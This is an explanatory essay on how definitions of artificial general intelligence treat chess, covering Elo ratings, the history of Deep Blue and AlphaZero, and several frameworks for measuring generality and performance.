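# Must a general intelligence be able to play chess? Definitions of AGI and the tests of generality

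## General and narrow intelligence, and what mastering chess can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose abilities are broad rather than confined to one kind of task. Researchers disagree about how broad and how strong those abilities must be. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that researchers took up the term partly in reaction to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They felt that their field was teaching computers single tasks and losing sight of broadly capable machines.

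Deep Blue was a narrow system, a program built for one task or a small family of tasks. Today's chess engines, such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, are also narrow. They take a position, examine possible continuations and return the move that scores best, but they cannot do unrelated tasks such as summarising a letter.

A language model starts from a task that looks just as narrow. Developers train it to predict the next word in a text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. But predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and the resulting model can translate, write code or suggest a chess move. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom the science writer George Musser interviewed, thinks that a machine that masters language also gains a much broader capacity. Language and other abilities are more separate in people, some of whom can still play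 chess after losing their speech to brain damage.

The range of tasks a system can attempt is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person but does nothing else. The first version of ChatGPT would attempt an essay, a computer program or a sum, but it was not reliably good at any of them. Musser makes this distinction in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article prompted by OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived. Musser calls calculators superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate.

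*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), puts the two dimensions in a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top. It places ChatGPT on the general side at the lowest level of AI performance, about that of an unskilled human. It places Stockfish on the narrow side at the highest level, above all humans. It too classes calculator software as narrow, but does not count it as AI.

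Their grid has only two columns for generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Game programs give the objection some support. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is broader than Stockfish, yet the grid puts both in the narrow column.

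Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to place a system on either dimension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) names several common benchmarks for language models, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A series of chess games against a fixed opponent can also serve as a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues want test items kept private, because a system that produces solutions it has already seen gives little evidence of general intelligence. Chess openings have this problem, since a model can reproduce them from published games.

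### Doing or learning, and which tasks

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more basic complaint about benchmarks in 2019. He argued that scores measure skill, and that a developer with enough training data can achieve skill without producing any general ability to reason. His argument favors a definition of AGI based on learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions by two questions, one of which is whether a system has to do the tasks or be able to learn them.

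Morris and colleagues quote both performance and learning definitions of AGI. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This is a performance definition because it concerns what the system can already do. Murray Shanahan gives a learning definition, under which an unspecialised AI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A machine that has never encountered chess but could learn it in an afternoon lacks a skill that a performance definition may require, but it could still meet Shanahan's definition.

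The other question is which tasks are in scope. There are four common answers, and chess fares differently under each.

- Anything. The scope takes in every task that a machine could in principle carry out, including those that no human can attempt. Chess is in, as one game among endlessly many.
- Anything important. Predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence belongs here, although people cannot do it unaided. Chess belongs only if it counts as important.
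- Anything humans can do. Chess is in, because people play it. Many definitions narrow this scope to cognitive tasks, which leaves chess in and removes plumbing.
- Anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter is of this kind, with its "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Few people earn a living from chess, and the word "most" would let a system skip it anyway.

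Morris and colleagues want AGI tests to use tasks that people value, and they include social and artistic value as well as economic value. This gives chess a fair claim to be included, which it would hardly have if wages were the only measure of value.

### Four levels of chess, and two further choices

Even people who agree that chess is in scope may have very different abilities in mind when they speak of mastering it.

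The least demanding sense of mastering chess is legal play, which means finishing games without making an illegal move. This requires state tracking, or keeping a correct record of a changing situation, which in chess means knowing which piece stands on which square. The system must also apply the rules, such as the one that a king may not move into check. Human tournaments are slightly more lenient. Under Article 7 of the Laws of Chess, published by the International Chess Federation (FIDE), a player's first completed illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the second normally loses the game. Legal play is no evidence of skill, since a program that picks legal moves at random never breaks a rule but loses to almost anybody.

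Club strength means being able to compete with ordinary club players. The United States Chess Federation originally aimed to put its average club player at a rating of 1500, which gives a rough idea of the level. Many people who know the rules play well below that level.

Best-human strength means beating the world's leading players. Magnus Carlsen led the world rankings in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. This standard changes as the top players' strength changes. Carlsen's rating was his lowest since November 2010.

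Engine strength means scoring level with the best chess engines. No human can do that, so a definition of general intelligence that requires engine strength excludes every human.

At each level, critics may require that the system already play that well, or only that it could learn to with instruction and practice. A test of learning needs limits on the number of practice games and the amount of computing, because without them almost any trainable program could pass. It also needs to specify whether engineers may retrain the system or whether it has to improve by itself in use.

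The last choice is whether the player may use tools, such as a diagram of the current position, a program that lists the legal moves, or a complete chess engine. Much of this depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what the model sees, what it may retry and which tools it may use. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They concede that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. In chess, a language model that passes each position to the engine Stockfish and repeats the answer plays at engine strength without choosing any moves itself.

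| Level | Already able | Able to learn | What a tool could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal play | Finishes games with no illegal move | Does so after studying the rules and practising | A list of the legal moves |
| Club strength | Scores about half against average club players | Reaches that score within a set amount of practice | A warning before a blunder |
| Best-human strength | Outscores the top of FIDE's list | Gets there within a set amount of training | An engine's choice of move |
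| Engine strength | Scores about half against the leading engines | Gets there within a set amount of training | The very engine it has to match |

"Master chess" has sixteen readings, because there are four levels of play, two positions on learning and two on tools. The claim that a general intelligence must master chess ranges from modest, if it means the system could learn to play legally with a diagram in front of it, to extreme, if it means the system can already match Stockfish unaided.

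### What an Elo rating measures

Except for legal play, all these levels need a measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player's expected score, the average number of points per game that the ratings predict, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. For equal players d is 0 and the expected score is one half.

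Against an opponent rated 200 points higher, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 3.16), or 0.24. Over 100 games, that player should score about 24 points, which could mean 24 wins and 76 losses, or 48 draws and 52 losses. The formula does not distinguish between these results. The table in the FIDE (2023) rating regulations also gives 0.24 for the weaker player and 0.76 for the stronger one.

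At a gap of 800 points, 10^(800/400) is 100, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/101, just under 0.01, which is equivalent to one win or two draws in about a hundred games. FIDE's table uses a slightly different curve and rounds to two decimals, so it lists zero for any gap above 735. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* applies this to a grandmaster rated 2650 who plays someone rated 1900. The grandmaster gains nothing for a win, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat, because each game changes a rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores.

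In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the biostatistician Arthur Berg checked the Elo formula against a database of about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000. Berg found it largely accurate, except that it leaves out the advantage of moving first, which is worth about 35 points. Players who were much weaker than their opponents did somewhat better than the formula predicts, but in nearly 100,000 games between strong engines, the weaker engine did worse than predicted. The formula is therefore least reliable for very uneven pairings, such as a test of a weak program against Stockfish. If the program loses every game, the rating gap cannot be calculated from the result. FIDE's regulations call the difference "necessarily indeterminate" in such a case and enter a notional 800.

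Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared directly, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero; FIDE calls its scale "an arbitrary one". New players on the chess server Lichess start at 1500, and the median player stays close to that number. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, so a rating of 1500 is ordinary on Lichess but near the bottom of FIDE's list. The two also calculate ratings by different methods, but Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that a common method would not make the ratings comparable while the pools of players differ.

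Engines have their own rating pools, and ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* states that their ratings come purely from games between computers. One engine can also have several ratings. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, listed Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 for another. Comparing Carlsen's 2804 with these ratings is meaningless, because he has played no games in either pool. The comparison would predict that he scores one point in about 1,670 games using the first rating, or one in about 366 using the second.

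Linking two rating pools requires players who compete in both. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates engines from controlled matches and runs some of them as bots on Lichess to provide such a link, but it still describes its ratings and Lichess's as "not directly comparable". A language model's Elo rating likewise means little unless we know which opponents it played.

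## How chess became a test of machine intelligence and lost that role

For much of the twentieth century, many researchers accepted some version of the idea that a machine that plays chess well must be intelligent. Almost every person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation, plan a journey and learn a new card game, so skill at chess looked like a sign of much wider ability. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), a history of computer chess, describes how the computer industry of the 1950s and 1960s even sought out chess players when hiring programmers.

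In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) called the game an ideal place to start, partly because its moves and goal are sharply defined and partly because people generally believe that skilful play requires thinking. If a machine played well, people would therefore have to either admit that mechanised thinking is possible or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon did not say which they should choose. He also hoped that the methods would carry over to other machines, including ones that translate languages, route telephone calls or orchestrate a melody.

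In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, claimed that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger quotes the line from a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but it goes back to the 1958 paper.) But according to Ensmenger, they wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

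The boldest version came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his answer to whether any chess program would ever beat everyone. Hofstadter guessed that a program might, but that it would have general intelligence and a temperament to match, rather than being only a chess program. It might turn down a game, saying "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Hofstadter labelled this a speculation, but events could prove it wrong.

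### Search and evaluation, from Shannon to Deep Blue

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. Shannon showed that this is impossible in practice. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 1,000^40, or 10^120. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

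Shannon's alternative was to look a few moves ahead and then estimate which side has the better position. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In Shannon's illustrative version, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each weak pawn subtracts half a point from its owner's score, and each available legal move adds a tenth of a point. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight, and White has one more weak pawn and ten more legal moves than Black, the evaluation is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1, or 2.5 points in White's favour.

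The program then applies a rule called minimax, which assumes that White picks the move leading to the highest score and Black picks the reply leading to the lowest. In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first. A deeper search alternates in the same way over more moves.

Shannon expected a program that examined every line to a fixed depth to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would require about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a million evaluations a second. He preferred a selective program, which would pick out promising lines and follow them further, as people do. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move.

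Faster hardware proved that forecast wrong. Minimax programs won the computer tournaments of the early 1970s, and according to Ensmenger, programmers then almost completely abandoned the selective approach. Minimax was easy to program, and the same program played better on each new generation of computers.

IBM's Deep Blue took this approach to its limit, with 480 custom chips that generated moves and evaluated positions. It could examine about 200 million positions a second and looked six to eight moves ahead on average. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) gives a top speed of 330 million positions a second, compared with the few dozen that Garry Kasparov could evaluate before having to move. Deep Blue's chess knowledge was mostly in its evaluation function. People had built this function by hand, deciding which features of a position mattered and by how much. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat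 Kasparov, the world champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match.

These methods could not summarise a letter, because minimax needs an opponent, a list of legal moves and a score for each outcome, and the custom chips worked only for chess. The methods could fail even at another board game. A chess position has about 40 legal moves, but a Go position can have up to 361, far too many for a program to examine them all to any depth.

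### What people concluded from Deep Blue

Hofstadter gave up his 1979 guess before Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a match. In February 1996 Kasparov lost the first game to an earlier version of the machine but won the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

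Davis accepted that events had disproved the guess, and pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer basic questions even about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.) Davis still agreed with Hofstadter that a reasoner who can step back from a game and think about it has abilities that Deep Blue lacked, and credited them for Kasparov's 1996 victory. Kasparov's loss in 1997 removed that evidence, as Davis had expected, but Davis held that such a reasoner would remain far more adaptable outside chess.

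Critics gave different reasons for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent. The philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator and insisted that human intelligence requires consciousness. Other commentators objected that it searched blindly, without understanding the position. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) rejected the second objection. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron's activity looks as blind as a chess program's. He added that grandmasters cannot settle the matter by reporting how they think, since they are unaware of most of what their brains do. McDermott used Hofstadter's image of flight for the opposite purpose, comparing the denial that Deep Blue thinks about chess to the denial that an airplane flies because its wings do not flap.

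McDermott nevertheless credited Deep Blue with only a little intelligence, because it was "so narrow". It could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game it had just won. This objection does not depend on a theory of consciousness or on a view about how a machine ought to choose its moves. Simon told The Spokesman-Review that he would call what Deep Blue does thinking, but even he could have accepted the objection, since a machine may be able to think about one subject and be useless at every other.

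### The fruit fly of AI

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had wanted researchers to use chess to study how intelligence works, rather than to win games. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) credits the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod with calling chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study *Drosophila*, a fruit fly, because it is cheap to feed and produces a new generation within two weeks. Chess was supposed to be a similarly convenient subject for AI researchers.

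McCarthy illustrated the difference with an endgame in which White wins by walking the king around a chain of pawns and capturing one of them. A person notices that Black's king has to stay close enough to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen. As long as it does so, its individual moves hardly matter, and the plan is no harder to find if White's king starts further away. The computer scientist Hans Berliner had used the position in 1974 to argue that programs needed overall plans of this kind. In 1989 McCarthy asked competitors at the computer chess world championship to try it on their programs. All the programs solved it within twenty seconds by brute force, without the kind of planning that might have been useful elsewhere.

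After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997) compared writing programs for chess tournaments to a genetics devoted to breeding fruit flies for racing: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Programmers had given up some methods that harder problems require, such as discarding unpromising moves early, and had never developed others, such as dividing a position into parts. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. He thought people would play almost as well as on a normal board because they would treat its regions separately, while the programs of the day could not search deeply. Hofstadter was also disappointed. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in a profile excerpted by The Dish.

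### AlphaZero

Deep Blue's knowledge came from its engineers, so one could still argue that a machine would have to be intelligent to teach itself to master chess. Shannon had already called the inability to learn from mistakes the chief weakness of his design. He suggested a second program that would adjust the evaluation function based on the results of games, but he knew of no practical way to do it.

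In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, which started with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Its neural network, a program whose numerical settings change during training, takes in a position and estimates how promising each move is and how the game is likely to end. A search uses these estimates to choose which lines to explore further. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training then brings the network's move estimates closer to the moves the search preferred, and its forecasts closer to the actual results. Better estimates make the search stronger, which provides better examples for the next round of training.

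After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That score, 64 points out of 100, corresponds to a gap of about 100 Elo rating points. Critics objected to the conditions Stockfish had played under, but DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had also won a 1,000-game match under revised conditions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it was much closer than Deep Blue to the selective player that Shannon had wanted.

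The learning procedure was more general than the player it produced. DeepMind used it for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. The procedure also depends on exact rules, which let a computer simulate millions of games, and on a clear result at the end of each one. Summarising a letter has no such rules or clear result. When DeepMind adapted the method in 2022 to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, its researchers first had to restate the problem as a game.

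### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Inferring general intelligence from chess assumes that every system that masters chess is generally intelligent. Deep Blue is a counterexample, because it beat the best human player and could do nothing else. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the narrower claim that any machine that teaches itself to master chess is generally intelligent. Hofstadter's guess that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess fails for the same reason, because it means that beating everyone at chess guarantees general intelligence.

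The converse claim is that mastering chess is necessary for general intelligence, which means that every generally intelligent system masters it. Only a generally intelligent system that has not mastered chess could refute this. Deep Blue and AlphaZero are not generally intelligent, so they are not evidence on this question, and the 1997 match does not show that a general intelligence need not play chess. Language models are more relevant because they have much broader abilities but have played chess unevenly.

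These programs also did not show that chess skill is a poor sign of wider ability in people. The link between the two depends on how people become good at chess, and it need not hold for machines that play well by other means.

### Moravec's paradox

People believed that chess demands general intelligence partly because the game feels hard. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but very difficult to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Moravec attributed this pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and people find it hard because they are not especially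 well equipped for it.

Deep Blue needed a person to sit at the board and move the pieces for it. Chess suits computers, and attracted Shannon, because a few symbols describe the whole position and the rules specify every permitted move. To pick up a knight, a robot must first find it in a camera image, and no rulebook lists the ways its arm could move.

Moravec's paradox is a rough pattern with many exceptions. Programs have since become very good at recognising objects in photographs, while computers failed at some abstract problems for decades. Moravec's evolutionary explanation is also only a hypothesis. But his examples are good reason to doubt that a task which is hard for people must draw on most of what makes them intelligent, and inferring general intelligence from chess skill depends on that assumption.

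### The complaint about moving goalposts

In *Happy Deep Blue Day*, Davies (2006) complains that people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence as soon as a computer program has it. AI researchers joke that the initials stand for "Almost Implemented". Critics who keep changing the standard in this way could deny intelligence to any machine, whatever it did. Shannon had anticipated this response in his second option, restricting the concept of thinking. In 1996 the technology forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. Twenty years later another narrow program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

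The complaint is fair when someone drops a test merely because a machine has passed it, but not when the test turns out to have measured something else. Researchers chose chess because they believed that playing it well required broad intelligence. That belief proved wrong when a program played superbly but failed at everything else. Dropping the test corrected the mistake without changing what anyone meant by intelligence. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, makes a similar argument about language models trained on chess, after a tiny model trained only on positions and their best moves outscored larger ones on puzzles.

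Looking at what critics asked for before the machine succeeded helps to distinguish correcting a mistaken standard from evading the result. The program Hofstadter imagined in 1979 could talk about poetry, and Deep Blue could not, so on this point the standard for general intelligence did not change. Hofstadter's view of chess itself is easier to criticise. The Spokesman-Review reports that he had once ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, and that a decade of progress by computers persuaded him to demote it. After Deep Blue's victory, MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* turned to creativity. That was at least an old demand, since Ada Lovelace had argued in the nineteenth century that computing machines cannot originate anything.

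Searle never accepted chess as a test, so he was not changing the standard after a machine had met it, but no score on any task would satisfy his demand for consciousness. A machine could meet McDermott's demand for breadth by doing more things, though McDermott did not specify how many would be enough or whether chess had to be one of them.

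## Definitions based on what a system can already do

A performance definition of AGI has to specify which tasks a machine must be able to do and how many, which McDermott left open. It also needs a comparator, the person or group whose ability sets the pass mark. Playing chess badly counts against a system only if chess is one of the tasks and the system plays worse than the comparator. Even then, the system may qualify, because most definitions let it fail some tasks.

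### Paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a written conversation. AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the proposal.

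Nilsson's (2008) lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, give 22 examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. They include dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counsellor. The jobs cover manual as well as mental work, and a system is compared with an employee who does the job acceptably. Chess player is not among the examples. If it were on the full list, failing at chess would lower a system's score, the share of jobs it could do, by less than 0.07 percentage points. The slides mention game playing only as one of several activities that AI researchers had tried to program because people thought they required intelligence. Nilsson asked whether all these skills combined would amount to human-level AI, and left the question open.

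Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since people do all those jobs. But no one person is a competent geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor, so people do them all only collectively. A large collection of narrow programs, one for each job, could pass the test the same way. Nilsson did not want researchers to take that route, and argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted the passage in which he argued this as a practical goal for the field. The paper gave Deep Blue as the classic example of the opposite approach, because its engineers would have had to reprogram it substantially for any other kind of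 problem.

*What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) describes the employment test as even more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. Chess would hardly matter in the college test either, since students can graduate without knowing how to play.

OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by work, but requires it to "outperform" people. A machine that did every job exactly as well as an ordinary employee would get full marks on Nilsson's test but fail the charter's. The charter does not specify whether AGI must outperform the average worker or the best one. It also requires the system to be "highly autonomous", which would exclude a skilled system that needs a person to direct each step.

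The required share, "most economically valuable work", could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages. Suppose that desk work takes up 40% of working hours and earns 60% of wages. A system that outperformed people at all desk work but no manual work would then be AGI if OpenAI counted wages, but not if it counted hours. Failing at chess would hardly affect the result by either measure, but an underlying weakness might. A system that loses track of the pieces might also lose track of stock in a warehouse, and that would count against it under the charter's definition because warehouses pay people to track stock.

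Morris and colleagues object that a test based on economic value may miss parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, that wages reflect only indirectly. They also think the test implies that a system must be in use, although laws or social resistance could keep a capable system out of use. OpenAI has since put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which covered a new statement of principles by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

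### Any cognitive task

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can do. This definition covers cognitive tasks whether or not anyone is paid to do them, so it includes chess, bridge and crosswords but not roofing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has disputed whether even people are general in Hassabis's sense.

Taken alone, the word "any" would rule out a machine that can't do even one cognitive task that people can do, such as playing chess. "Pretty much" allows some exceptions, without specifying how many. Chess would be an awkward exception, because millions of people play it and children can learn the rules in an afternoon. A skill that only a few specialists have would be easier to exempt.

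How well the system has to play depends on which people Hassabis means. If he means typical adults, the standard is low, since many adults don't know the rules and most of the others play below club strength. A system that can finish a legal game might well pass. If he means anything that at least one person can do, the system has to be able to beat nearly every grandmaster, because Magnus Carlsen can. Morris and colleagues point out the same gap in Legg and Goertzel's older definition, which covers the cognitive tasks that people can "typically" do. The word "typically" suggests the lower standard but doesn't specify which people or which tasks count.

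### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues replace the single pass mark with five levels of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Above the lowest level, "Levels of AGI" compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question. It would measure English writing, for instance, against adults who are literate and fluent in English. In chess, this excludes everyone who can't play, so a Competent system has to match the median chess player, who is much better than the median adult. But the paper does not specify who counts as a chess player, and the median person who knows the rules is far weaker than the median player with a FIDE rating.

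A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better or worse on particular ones. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and similar models Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them Emerging overall. Under this definition, a system could play chess at the Emerging level and still be a Competent AGI.

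"Levels of AGI" does not state what percentage of tasks a system must pass. It suggests that the figure is likely to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, including chess, and a system must pass 90. Chess then affects the result only for a system that passes exactly 89 of the other 99 tasks. A system that passes more of them qualifies without chess, and one that passes fewer fails even if it plays superbly.

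But they also write that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". Taken literally, this means that failing any one typical human task rules a system out, which is hard to reconcile with a pass mark below 100%. The two are easier to reconcile if a few failures are acceptable only when the tasks are too specialised to matter in practice. Chess is a borderline case, because it is far too common to be a specialised skill, yet many capable adults have never learned it.

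Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark that would settle such cases. They thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one paper and needed people from many organisations and disciplines. They also wanted testers to keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Scientific American notes that the framework also lacks a way to establish the human skill levels for comparison. In a later Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell and colleagues start from important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Under that approach, poor chess matters only if it reveals a weakness in one of those aspects.

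### Degrees of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the DeepMind grid has only two columns for generality, because forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how broad it is. They propose five degrees of generality, plus a zero level for systems that can't perform a task in any domain.

| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there | What failing at chess would mean |
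|---|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transferring the skill even to close relatives | AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go | Nothing, unless chess is the one task |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving cars | It has not mastered board games, but may have mastered another set |
| G.3 | Work successfully across domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Very little |
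| G.4 | Work successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | None | Very little |
| G.5 | Do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks | None | It does not qualify |

Only the top level, G.5, requires a system to play chess. So on this scale, someone who says that a system can't be generally intelligent because it fails at chess must be using "general" to mean G.5. AlphaZero's learning procedure fits G.2, but each network it trained fits G.1.

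A higher level does not always include the abilities of the lower ones. A system can reach G.3 by working successfully in several domains without having mastered board games, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of G.2. ChatGPT-3.5 therefore counts as more general than a program that masters every board game, although the program would beat it at all of them. This is reasonable for a measure of breadth, but a system's level also depends on what counts as a domain. If chess is only a small part of a domain called "games" or "planning", a system might work successfully in that domain while playing chess badly.

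### Measuring breadth without assuming a hidden trait

Some researchers treat test scores as signs of an underlying trait, intelligence, that explains why a system does well at many things. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should leave this trait out and measure breadth of performance directly. They compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their standing on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. This counts against using puzzle scores to predict which models people will prefer, but is weaker evidence against the trait itself, because people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

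They also reject the idea that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability. In their thought experiment, an engineer designs a robot for handball and badminton, and it then fails at polo. They stipulate this outcome, so it illustrates the worry without showing how often it happens. Their alternative is to define generality as expected performance across a whole environment of tasks. With a finite number of tasks, this is

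generality = the sum over all tasks of (probability that the task comes up) × (score on that task)

where each score lies between 0 and 1. If chess comes up once in a thousand tasks, a system that scores 0 at chess and 1 at everything else has a generality of 0.999. If the environment is a games club where every second task is chess, the same system scores 0.5. The formula does not supply the probabilities, so somebody still has to choose them.

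Dhar and colleagues recognise that a plain average also hides where the failures lie. Two systems can have the same average although one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Chess is a good illustration, since a language model that solves research problems but moves a bishop like a knight is failing at something easy. They therefore look at how success changes with difficulty. If ψ(h) is the average score on tasks of difficulty h, and m is the average difficulty of the tasks the system succeeds at, they define the spread S by

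S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh

and measure generality as 1/S. A small spread is supposed to identify a system that succeeds on easier tasks and then declines cleanly.

The formula does not do this reliably. Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 2. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has S² = 1/12, which gives a generality of about 3.5. A system that fails at everything up to difficulty 1 and solves everything above it gets the same figure. A system that solves all the tasks has S² = 2/3 and a generality of only about 1.2, so it counts as the least general of the three. It is still sensible to examine which tasks a system fails, but evaluators would need to use the whole curve rather than this number.

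### Were language models already general in 2023?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 for a threshold well below most of these standards, saying that the language models of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They call a system narrow if it performs a predetermined set of tasks for which engineers explicitly trained it, even if the set is large. By this definition, a program trained on fifty games would still be narrow, like Deep Blue.

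Language models can attempt tasks that their designers did not anticipate. A user can describe a new task in the prompt, with or without examples, and the model can often do it without further training. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of finding "equiantonyms", pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters. They consider this ability to take on new tasks especially important because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to anything a user can describe. They also note that the models cover many topics, tasks and languages, and can work with different kinds of input, such as text and images.

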